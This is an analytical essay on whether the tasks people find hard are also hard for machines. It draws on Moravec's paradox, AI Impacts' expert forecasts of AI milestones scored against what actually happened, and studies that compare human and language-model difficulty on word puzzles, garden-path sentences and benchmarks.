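# Human difficulty as a guide to machine difficulty in AI forecasting

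## What does it mean for a task to be hard, for a person and for a machine?

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often give dates for milestones, such as the first year in which a machine wins a medal in a mathematics contest or folds a basket of laundry. Setting such a date requires some idea of how hard the task is, and the handiest guide is how hard people find it. This guide has led forecasters to expect some milestones too late and others too early. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's strongest school pupils problems that most adults could not begin, yet systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored at gold-medal level in July 2025, earlier than most forecasters had expected. Folding laundry took longer than expected. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) recounts how several companies spent years on folding machines and largely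 fell short. It also describes a robot from the French startup Gobano Robotics that folded only white towels during an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. Gobano puts the robot's success rate at 99.5 percent, and it worked at 68 percent of a human worker's pace.

### From feeling hard to arriving late

Forecasters rarely write down the reasoning behind expectations like these, perhaps because it seems too obvious. If a task feels hard to people, the reasoning goes, it is hard in itself, so machines will master it late. Likewise, folding a shirt takes no thought, so it must be simple, and a robot will soon manage it. A workshop report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), describes this reasoning in similar terms in its summary of a talk by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Mitchell argued that people tend to treat what is subjectively difficult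 as difficult "in some objective sense", and so they expect chess and Go to be hard for AI systems, and perception and common sense to be comparatively easy.

Both inferences can fail. Calling a task hard in itself assumes that one scale of difficulty holds for every solver. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives two tasks that make such a scale look doubtful: multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head, and drawing a box around each cat in a photograph. People find the multiplication very hard and the cats easy. Computers could multiply such numbers in the 1950s, but software did not match people at locating the cats until the 2010s. Which task is harder therefore depends on the solver.

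The difficulty of a task is also a weaker guide to when machines will be able to do it than it seems. The timing depends on whether anyone tries, how much the work costs, and what training data exist, so a task that would be easy for machines may still come late because of a lack of interest.

Some prominent AI researchers have judged how hard a task is for machines by how hard it is for people. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who held that "everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level", which Simon took to be the time a person needs to recognize their mother. On that view, recognition itself was not worth studying. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on data), offered the rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental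 task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Mitchell treats Ng's rule as a repeat of Simon's mistake. That seems a little harsh, since image and speech recognition, which take people very little time, are among the successes that Mitchell credits to deep learning. The trouble with the rule is that people can also judge in under a second whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road, so thinking time doesn't distinguish that task from naming the animal in a picture. Mitchell also asked for whom Go was challenging when researchers at Google DeepMind described it as among "the most challenging of domains".

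### Measuring difficulty for people

"Hard" can refer to several different quantities, even when only people attempt the task. The simplest is the success rate, the share of a stated group who get the task right under stated conditions. The group and the conditions both matter, since most adults would fail at ten-digit multiplication in their heads, but most could do it with pencil, paper and enough time. Other measures are the minutes or hours a competent person needs, the years of training required before attempting the task at all, the effort people report feeling, and the gap between an average performer and the best.

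These measures often conflict. Recognizing a tumor on a scan may take a radiologist only seconds and feel like little strain, but learning to do it takes more than a decade of education. Stuffing a thousand envelopes takes all day and requires no education, so it is harder than reading the scan when measured by time and easier when measured by training.

A long calculation can also be easy by one measure and hard by another. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes William Shanks, who by 1873 had worked out 707 digits of π by hand. A patient schoolchild could do almost any single step, but the whole calculation took Shanks several years, and one mistake spoiled every digit after the 527th. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits within a few months. The calculation was hard for Shanks because it took so many simple steps, all of which had to be right, and conventional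 computers are built for that kind of work.

Knowledge can take a long time to discover and still consist of few facts. *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982) uses calculus as an example. Galileo saw the need for it but could not invent it, while any student can learn it today. In 1961 James Slagle wrote a program that solved calculus problems at the level of college students and contained only about 100 facts. Years of schooling are therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge a machine needs.

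The spread in human performance may be what people have in mind when they call a task hard. Erdil suggests that people judge difficulty by how far the best performers surpass the median person, or the person doing the judging. Chess then looks harder than language, and language harder than controlling one's muscles, since nearly everyone walks about equally well and very few people play chess like a grandmaster. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related point in 1991, that people don't appreciate seeing and moving as skills because everyone has them. Erdil calls the wider picture speculative and reports no measurements of how people make such judgments, but it would explain how an enormously complicated skill can seem trivial to everyone.

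### Measuring difficulty for machines

Felt effort doesn't apply as a measure of difficulty when the solver is a machine. Forecasters mostly measure difficulty by the success rate of a given system at a given date, or by the date on which any system first succeeds. Both measures need a careful statement of the task. Moravec reported that by 1991 Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, provided that somebody entered the moves on a keyboard. Robotics at the time could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces. Whether machines had mastered chess therefore depended on whether the task included physically moving the pieces.

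The same problem arises with the towel robot, which succeeded 99.5 percent of the time, but on white towels in one laundry and at about two thirds of human speed. A forecaster who predicted a date for "a robot that folds laundry" must decide whether this counts, and two forecasters who decide differently may disagree by years about when the milestone was reached.

Machine difficulty also changes faster than human difficulty. People's success rate at mental multiplication changes little from one decade to the next, while a success rate for AI systems can go out of date within months. Difficulty depends on the kind of machine too, since a language model working without tools may make multiplication errors that a pocket calculator would not.

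Most current forecasts concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Tokens are chunks of text, often several letters long, so the model receives a common word as a single unit rather than as separate letters. To set the adjustable numbers, developers first train the network on an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Developers don't write out the rules of the task, as Slagle did for calculus.

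In later training, the model produces whole answers, these are graded, and the training procedure makes highly graded answers more likely. Sometimes the grades are based on people's preferences. When a program can grade the answers, by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running a piece of software against tests, developers call the grade a verifiable reward. They can run such a check millions of times without paying a person to do it. Some tasks are much easier to grade this way than others, but this has little to do with how hard people find them. Many recent robots run on the same family of networks, trained also on recordings of physical movement.

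### Comparing two rankings

Suppose that each task on a list has a place in a difficulty ranking for people and another in a ranking for machines. Spearman's rank correlation puts a single figure on how far the two agree. Its symbol is the Greek letter ρ (rho), and it runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones, with values near 0 where knowing one order gives no help in guessing the other. When no two tasks tie, the formula is

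ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tasks, d is the difference between a task's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squares of those differences. Because of the squaring, one large disagreement weighs more than several small ones.

The ranks in the following table are invented, with 1 for the easiest task and 5 for the hardest.

| Task | Human rank | Machine rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
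| Fold a towel | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| Tidy a stranger's kitchen | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| Summarize a news article | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Solve a page of calculus problems | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply ten-digit numbers without paper | 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 36, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 36)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. A forecaster who went by human difficulty would have put these tasks in nearly the reverse of the right order. Real comparisons need more than five tasks, though, because 8 of the 120 ways to order five items give a ρ of −0.8 or lower, so chance alone would produce a result this low about one time in fifteen.

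The −0.8 hides some agreement between the two rankings in the table. Both put towels before kitchens and news articles before calculus. The human order holds among the chores and between those two desk tasks, but it breaks down when chores and desk work are ranked together. So a study confined to mathematics questions could find a clearly positive ρ, a study that mixed mathematics with housework could find a negative one, and both could be right. Erdil describes the overall correlation as weak at best, but still argues against the view that difficulty for people and for AI are unrelated. In Erdil's view, brains and artificial neural networks work on fundamentally similar principles, so one should expect some agreement, which the slow pace and peculiar priorities of natural selection then obscure.

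### Early statements of the mismatch

AI researchers have known about the mismatch for more than forty years. Marvin Minsky of MIT, another of the field's founders, wrote in 1980 that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best". His 1982 essay described programs that had acquired skills in the reverse of the order in which people learn them. In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had a program that found proofs in mathematical logic, a subject that college students found quite hard. Slagle's calculus program earned an A on an MIT exam in 1961. Around 1965 Daniel Bobrow's program solved high school algebra word problems. Only around 1970 could programs such as Terry Winograd's stack children's building blocks, rearrange them and put them in boxes.

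Minsky's explanation was that expert thinking can rely on a deep but narrow body of knowledge, while common sense draws on many kinds at once. Winograd's program needed on the order of a thousand fragments of knowledge, compared with a hundred for Slagle's, and more ways for its parts to interrupt and correct one another. Counting facts is a crude measure, though, and the four programs are a small sample that reflects what a few laboratories chose to attempt. Minsky and Seymour Papert also spent several years in the 1960s combining a mechanical hand and a television camera into a robot that could build with blocks. *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes the project under the heading *Easy Things Are Hard*. The robot needed hundreds of small programs for tasks such as finding the edges of the blocks, recognizing its own hand, and checking that each planned movement had taken place. Its builders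 also had to allow for the possibility that it would take a block out of the tower to make the tower higher.

The observation is nevertheless known as Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily be brought to an adult's level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that matching a one-year-old child in perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". *The Universal Robot* gave rough magnitudes. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about level in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. The last figure seems to rest on an estimate that began with the retina. Moravec compared the retina's circuitry with computer vision programs that did similar work, arrived at a billion computations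 a second, and scaled that up to ten trillion for the whole brain. That is a large extrapolation, so the factors of a million are best taken as a rough guide to the ordering.

In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Mitchell's 2021 essay lists the opposite belief, that easy things are easy and hard things are hard, among four well-known fallacies that experts still commit. The essay ends with open questions, including how to assess the difficulty of a domain for AI compared with people.

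The question stayed open because reversing the human ranking of difficulty can also give wrong forecasts, as Mitchell's own examples show. The essay names three things that people do without much thought and that had turned out to be the hardest for machines: making sense of a scene, walking down a crowded sidewalk and carrying on a conversation. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and machines could converse fluently within two years of the essay, well before they could walk down a crowded sidewalk. Anyone who had reversed the human ranking in 2021 would have wrongly expected conversation to remain one of the hardest tasks for machines.

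## In what order did experts expect AI milestones to fall, and in what order did they fall?

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers three times when machines will reach a long list of milestones, from beating people at Angry Birds to proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. It received answers from 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. All of them had recently published at leading AI venues, and between 15 and 21 percent of those invited took part. Machines have now reached enough of the milestones to compare the order researchers expected with the actual order.

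### What AI Impacts asked

Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The page for AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines a feasible task as one that a lab with the best resources "could implement in less than a year if they chose to". Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to, which rules out lack of interest as a reason for a late date. This definition also makes the forecasts harder to check, because a task can be feasible for years before anyone demonstrates it.

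The full descriptions set very different standards. Machines had to beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds and the fastest human runners over 5 kilometers of city streets. For laundry, they only had to match the speed and quality of the median clothing store employee. The history essay had to earn high grades in a high school class and get past plagiarism detectors. In the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, machines had to match the best human entrants. The theorem milestone required a system to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself.

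Each respondent saw only four tasks. The 2016 survey had 32 tasks and two wordings, so a typical median forecast rests on about 22 answers. In 2022 it rests on about 46. Medians from groups this small can move by several years by chance.

### Ten milestones and their dates

The table lists ten of the milestones in the order of their 2016 forecasts. The 2016 and 2022 columns give the year by which the median respondent saw an even chance of the milestone being reached. The 2022 figures come from Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), which graded both surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives most of the 2023 dates only on a chart, so the 2023 column shows each task's rank among that year's 39 tasks, with 1 for the soonest.

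| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Place in 2023 (of 39) | First met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 5 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | 3 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry like a store employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | 24 | Not yet |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 1 | 2021 |
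| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 12 | 2022 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | 31 | 2026 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | 26 | Not by June 2023 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | 30 | 2025 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | 38 | 2026 |

The 2023 respondents expected all but six of the 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. The six included proving publishable theorems, for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave a figure of 22 years (2045) in an earlier version of the paper.

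The dates up to 2023 are Alexander's, and the later ones involve some judgment. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. By October 2026, OpenAI's models had proved conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades. A strict reader might still consider the theorem milestone unmet, since people had posed those conjectures. The race milestone counts as met because a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in April 2026 faster than the human world record, although nobody raced it over 5 kilometers. The laundry milestone remains unmet because Gobano's towel-folding robot is slower than a person and handles only one kind of item.

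Some of the earlier dates are also open to dispute. The Python milestone is for a system given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, but the models that met it had trained on large amounts of public code. Alexander's table for the 2016 survey lists transcribing accented speech as achieved in 2022, but the table for the 2022 survey lists it as not yet achieved.

### The correlation between the two orders

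Calculating ρ requires a rank for each task in both orders. Tied tasks share the average of the places they fill. For example, three tasks had a 2016 forecast of 2026 and fill places 5 to 7, so each gets rank 6. The three tasks with no date must come after the seven that have one, but their order is unknown, so they share places 8 to 10 and each gets rank 9. This treats Angry Birds and the novel as still unmet today.

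| Milestone | Forecast rank (2016) | Actual rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Angry Birds | 2 | 9 | −7 | 49 |
| Laundry | 3 | 9 | −6 | 36 |
| History essay | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Python | 6 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Unsettled questions | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 km race | 6 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Bestselling novel | 8 | 9 | −1 | 1 |
| Putnam | 9 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Publishable theorems | 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 12.25 |

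The squared differences add up to 139.5. Because of the ties, the short formula for ρ is slightly off, and the exact version is

ρ = (A + B − Σd²) / (2√(AB))

where A is the sum of the squared distances of the forecast ranks from their average of 5.5, and B is the same sum for the actual ranks. Here A is 80.5 and B is 80, so ρ = (80.5 + 80 − 139.5) / (2 × 80.25) = 21/160.5, or about 0.13. Knowing the order that experts expected in 2016 would have given almost no help in guessing the order in which these ten milestones fell.

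Ten tasks are too few for much confidence in that figure, since ρ would have to reach about 0.65 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Counting the race as unmet changes ρ only slightly, to 0.14, but if a program had beaten the best Angry Birds players in 2024, ρ would be 0.41. A different set of ten tasks would also give a different ρ.

Angry Birds and laundry account for 85 of the 139.5 points of disagreement between the expected and actual orders, and the two mathematics milestones account for 28. Forecasters' tendency to place mathematics too late is better known, but they made larger errors in this list by placing a casual game and a household chore too early.

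The 2022 forecasts give a ρ of 0.12 for the same ten tasks. The 2023 forecasts give a higher ρ, 0.42, but machines had met four of the ten milestones before that survey began, and the respondents had by then seen ChatGPT write essays and programs. Of the six still open, machines have since reached the three that the researchers placed last (the Putnam, the race and the theorems) but not Angry Birds, laundry or the novel.

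### Two assessments of the surveys

Alexander was at first impressed by the 2016 survey. The researchers had predicted 2023 for the history essay and 2019 for poker, both exactly right, and their dates were not consistently too early or too late. The 2022 survey made the forecasts look less impressive. Its respondents gave a median of 2027 for poker, although a program called Pluribus had beaten professional players, including a World Series champion, in 2019. AI Impacts had kept the question only so that the two surveys would match. The respondents also predicted that AI would be able to write simple Python programs in 2025, when it had already done so in 2021.

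Alexander acknowledged that seeing a finished task on a list of future ones may have confused respondents. ChatGPT provided a fairer test because it came out about three months after the survey closed. Alexander's judges ruled that it met five further milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Across the whole list, Alexander put the correlation between the expected and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the method, which is consistent with the 0.12 from the ten tasks above.

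Levermore (2023), at the research organization Rethink Priorities, assessed the 2016 forecasts more favorably, using a Brier score across all 32 tasks. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90 percent scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

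Levermore looked at what AI systems had publicly achieved by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The forecasts used were those for five and a half years, which left labs the one year that the definition of "feasible" allows for building a system. Levermore rounded each forecast to 10, 50 or 90 percent, with these results:

| Chance given by the median respondent | Tasks | Met by February 2023 |
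|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1 | 1 |
| 50 percent | 7 | 3 |
| 10 percent | 24 | 6 |

The score comes to 0.21. Levermore then shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, so that laundry might get the forecast for the Putnam, and the score worsened to 0.31. Making every forecast later or sooner by a factor of 1.5 also worsened the score, to 0.26 and 0.29 respectively. Levermore judged from this that the experts had some idea of which areas would advance fastest.

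That conclusion is probably right, but the comparison with 0.31 makes it look stronger than it is. Levermore shuffled the forecasts only once, and that shuffle scored worse than average. Calculated from the table, the average over every possible shuffle is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine would score at least as well as the real forecasts. Levermore also estimated that the experts expected about nine of the 32 milestones by the deadline. Giving every task the same nine-in-32 chance would have scored 0.22, close to the experts' 0.21. As Levermore noted, the rounding puts the experts at a disadvantage, so their true forecasts may have been more informative than their score suggests.

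Levermore and Alexander disagree less than one would think from their numbers. Both thought the 2016 forecasts had held up reasonably well by early 2023, and Alexander's low correlation is for the 2022 survey. The results also depend heavily on when the forecasts are scored. In February 2023 no system could match the best Putnam entrants or routinely prove publishable theorems, so the low probabilities given to both tasks counted as successes. Within four years machines had done both, decades ahead of the 2016 medians.

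Both assessments also depend on who judges whether a milestone has been met. Levermore changed two verdicts after publication, on the computer game StarCraft and on explaining a program's moves, and the score went from 0.19 to 0.21. In February 2023 Levermore didn't yet count the history essay as achieved, because teachers had given ChatGPT's attempts poor marks, but Alexander counted it a few months later.

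### Did the researchers go by human difficulty?

AI Impacts didn't ask respondents for the reasons behind their dates, so their reasoning has to be inferred from the pattern of the forecasts. The conditions favored quick impressions, since AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told participants that the whole questionnaire would take around 15 minutes and asked them to "just give us your current best guesses".

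The forecasts seem partly to follow human difficulty. Grace (2017), who leads the surveys, reported that respondents expected only four of the 32 tasks to take more than ten years under both wordings. These were the Putnam, the publishable theorems, the bestseller, and translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual text. Very few people can do any of them. The forecasts for whole occupations also roughly followed the training that people need. The 2016 medians were 10 years for truck drivers, 13.5 for retail salespeople, 30 for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers. When the 2023 respondents named a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, followed by science. They may also have chosen these jobs because people in them would be needed to automate the others.

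Other forecasts don't follow human difficulty. Almost no one can win the World Series of Poker, yet the researchers expected AI to do it before anything else on the list. They gave AI an even chance of beating the best StarCraft players within five years. They thought it would take eight years to have the same chance of recognizing an animal in nature photographs after seeing one labeled picture of it, which a small child can do. Their estimate was ten years for assembling a Lego set, and also for playing an unfamiliar computer game for ten minutes and doing as well as a human novice. A forecaster who went only by human difficulty would have expected these last three well before poker and StarCraft.

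The researchers' knowledge of their own field explains these cases better. Games were a busy area of research in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The survey questions also gave respondents some evidence about machine difficulty. In the question on recognizing animals, they read that neural networks often needed hundreds of examples, and in the one on Atari games, they read how many of the games an existing program already played better than professional testers. Knowledge of current research could also account for the late dates for the Putnam and the theorems, since neural networks had achieved little in mathematics by 2016. But judging by human difficulty would lead to the same late dates, so we can't tell from these forecasts which kind of reasoning respondents used.

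The Angry Birds forecast, which proved too early, fits both explanations. The game is easy to pick up, but the milestone required beating the best players, and the question mentioned an annual competition for programs with that goal. A researcher could have chosen an early date because the game seems simple or because teams were already working on it. The laundry forecast is more likely to reflect human difficulty, since the task's description contained no information about the state of research and respondents still expected it sooner than the history essay. But a researcher who had seen a promising robot demonstration might also have said five or six years.

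### Effects of wording

The dates depended heavily on how the question was worded. The 2023 forecast for the history essay, which impressed Alexander, came from respondents who named a year for each probability. Those who gave a probability for each year put the chance at 25 percent within ten years and 50 percent within twenty, or a median of 2036. Grace reported that the median respondent thought 28 tasks were more likely than not within ten years under one wording, and 16 under the other.

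AI Impacts found an even larger gap when it asked about all human work at once. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others estimated when every occupation could be fully automated, after considering several particular jobs. Grace and colleagues report combined forecasts of 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations in the 2016 survey, and of 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 survey. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the date for tasks should not be earlier. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap.

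The individual answers behind such figures vary widely. In 2023, the middle half of respondents gave machines a 30 to 90 percent chance of being able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). The forecasts also depend on how the answers are combined. When Adamczewski merged the questions on tasks and occupations, and used medians where AI Impacts had used averages, the date by which full automation had an even chance moved to 2073.

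Wording had much less effect on the order of the milestones. Ranking the ten tasks in the table by their estimated chance within ten years gives nearly the same order as ranking them by median date (ρ = 0.86). The essay moves down three places and the novel drops to last, but under both wordings games and laundry come first, and mathematics and the novel come late. Since two separate groups produced nearly the same order, they must have shared some idea of which tasks were harder for machines. Wording therefore can't explain why respondents expected laundry before the Putnam, though it can explain why a date was wrong by a decade or more.

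### A habit of naming the same distance

Alexander suspected that many respondents were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable. In 2016 they had placed easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away, and the hardest-sounding about fifty. Repeating those numbers in 2022 would make every date six years later, whatever had happened in between. The median shift was three years, halfway between keeping the original date and repeating the same number of years. For example, the history essay moved from 2023 to 2025 and the 5-kilometer race from 2026 to 2032. Grace and colleagues likewise found later forecasts in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks they could compare, although AI had advanced quickly in the meantime.

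The habit isn't universal. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 and found that they expected many milestones sooner than respondents had in 2016. The habit is also compatible with human difficulty as an explanation. Someone who always answers three, ten or fifty years still has to choose among those answers for each task, and Alexander suggests that they went by how hard the task sounded. For most people, that probably depends a good deal on how hard the task would be for them, though an AI researcher's impression will also reflect what programs have failed at.

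The researchers therefore most likely relied on both technical knowledge and human difficulty. Where they knew of a program that was making progress, or of a specific weakness in neural networks, they seem to have used that knowledge even when it contradicted human difficulty. For tasks that few of them had worked on, they may have gone by how hard the tasks are for people. That would explain the early date for laundry and the very late ones for mathematics and bestselling fiction, but this is an inference, since there is no record of their reasons.

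The three most distant forecasts in 2016 also changed the most. By 2022 the median had moved 14 years earlier for the novel, 29 for the theorems and 24 for the Putnam. The Putnam forecast was now 2027, the same year as laundry, so respondents no longer expected the Putnam to take decades longer. The new date was uncertain. When Grace and colleagues tested whether the Putnam forecast had changed again by 2023, the confidence interval for the change ran from about five years later to eleven years earlier. Even so, the 2022 median was off by only two years from DeepSeek's result, compared with 26 years for the 2016 median.

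## Do people and AI systems find the same questions hard?

The milestone surveys compare forecasts with dates. They don't measure how hard a task is for people or for machines, so they can't show how well one predicts the other. A more direct method is to give people and AI systems the same questions. Researchers have done this with medical exams, word puzzles, trivia and deliberately confusing sentences, and found correlations between human and machine difficulty ranging from about −0.3 to above 0.9. Part of that spread reflects real differences between kinds of question, but much of it comes from how each study measured difficulty.

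### How item response theory estimates difficulty

Success rates can mislead when strong solvers attempted some questions and weak solvers attempted others. Item response theory, a standard tool in educational testing, separates the difficulty of the question from the ability of the solver. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, each solver has an ability θ (theta) and each question, or item, has a difficulty β (beta) on the same scale. The chance of a right answer is

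P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

A solver whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73 percent if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and falls to 12 percent if ability is two units lower.

Researchers estimate the solvers' abilities and the questions' difficulties together from a grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each solver and a column for each question. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make that grid most probable. When the solvers are AI models, the estimated difficulties measure machine difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, applied the method to six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), using between 4,354 and 5,870 language models for each. They then tested models that were not used in the estimates.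 These models' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest, so the order of difficulty estimated from the first group of models also held for the new ones.

If every solver attempts every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as their success rates, so studies that use only success rates lose nothing when they compare rankings. The model also assumes that, apart from chance, one order of difficulty holds for all solvers. Fitting it to people and machines together would build in that assumption when the aim is to test whether both find the same questions hard. Researchers therefore estimate difficulty separately for each group and then correlate the two sets of estimates.

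### Evidence of agreement

American pupils who do well in the AMC mathematics contests can go on to the AIME, which has harder problems. *RIDE* (2025) gives the scores of 23 models on problems from both contests, and 21 of them scored lower on the AIME. Of the other two, Grok-4 solved every problem and one Qwen model did slightly better on the AIME. The order of difficulty was therefore the same for nearly all the models as for people, though the comparison covers only two contests.

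Dutch word puzzles allow a finer comparison. For *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote puzzles in which three clues point to different meanings of one word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a legal profession all lead to *advocaat*. Nine native speakers supplied three answers to each of 200 puzzles. The table shows how often three of the models solved the puzzles in each group.

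| Model | No person right (43 puzzles) | One right (47) | Two right (53) | All three right (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

All three models did better on the puzzles that more people solved. One reason is that people and models both did better when the answer was a familiar word. The answer's frequency in Dutch news text had a correlation of 0.34 with human success and 0.45 with model accuracy.

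GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5 percent of the puzzles that all three people got wrong. Van Noord and Voors inspected these puzzles and found no single explanation. Three wrong answers are weak evidence that a puzzle is hard, which makes the result less surprising. People got 54 percent of the answers right overall, so if every puzzle had been equally hard, about 19 of the 200 would have had no correct human answer by chance. The actual number was 43.

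Agreement also appears when researchers compare whole tasks. El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *HUME*, gave people and nine language models the same 19 combinations of task and language. The tasks were sorting texts into categories, ranking search results by relevance and rating how similar two sentences are. Human and model scores correlated at ρ = 0.52. With only 19 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. The human scores also came from just one or two people per task, who judged 20 to 50 examples.

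Part of the 0.52 may reflect faults in the tasks. One dataset required a single emotion label for sentences such as "I am feeling very indecisive and spontaneous", and human answers matched the official label only 45.8 percent of the time. People and models both lose marks when the answer key is arbitrary, which overstates how closely human and model difficulty match.

The highest correlation comes from sentences that psychologists use because readers misunderstand them. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested people and 31 models on seven types of these sentences. Four were garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation that later words overturn. People saw one word every half second and had five seconds to answer a question. Each person read only one sentence,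 so nobody could improve with practice. People averaged 28 percent correct, which is worse than guessing on mostly yes-or-no questions, because the sentences mislead readers.

The table gives one example of each type, where 1 is the easiest. GPT-5 was on its low thinking setting, so it generated little reasoning before answering.

| Example | Garden path? | People | GPT-5 | Human rank | GPT-5 rank |
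|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Yes | 41.7% | 65% | 1 | 4 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | No | 36.9% | 100% | 2 | 1 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | No | 32.3% | 98% | 3 | 2 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | Yes | 29.7% | 45% | 4 | 5.5 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | No | 28.0% | 83% | 5 | 3 |
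| The complex houses married soldiers. | Yes | 18.5% | 45% | 6 | 5.5 |
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Yes | 13.3% | 32% | 7 | 7 |

These ranks give a ρ of 0.68. Among the open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained network), ρ generally rose with size. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest ρ of the 31 models, at 0.93. With only seven types, ρ must reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the best of 31 results probably overstates the agreement somewhat.

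Garden-path sentences caused most of the disagreement. People found them only a little harder than the other types on average, while GPT-5 answered 47 percent of the garden-path questions correctly and 94 percent of the rest. Amouyal and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the other types strain working memory, which models have more of, whereas a garden-path sentence requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation. On its high thinking setting, GPT-5 answered about 88 percent of the garden-path questions correctly, so these sentences were largely no longer an exception.

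### Evidence of disagreement

Kordi and colleagues compared their machine difficulties with several measures that researchers use to label questions as easy or hard for people, including school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and the length of the answer. Most correlations were close to zero. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 academic questions, they were mostly zero or negative, and the correlation with answer length was −0.28. The correlation between machine difficulty and the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on grade-school word problems but −0.08 on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark.

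Kordi and colleagues concluded that what is hard for language models differs from what people consider hard, but their measures do not include how often people answered correctly. A long answer may be easy to write, and a question from a higher grade may be easy for someone who has taken the course. The measures also did not consistently agree with one another. The results are a good reason to distrust difficulty labels on benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence of how people would have scored.

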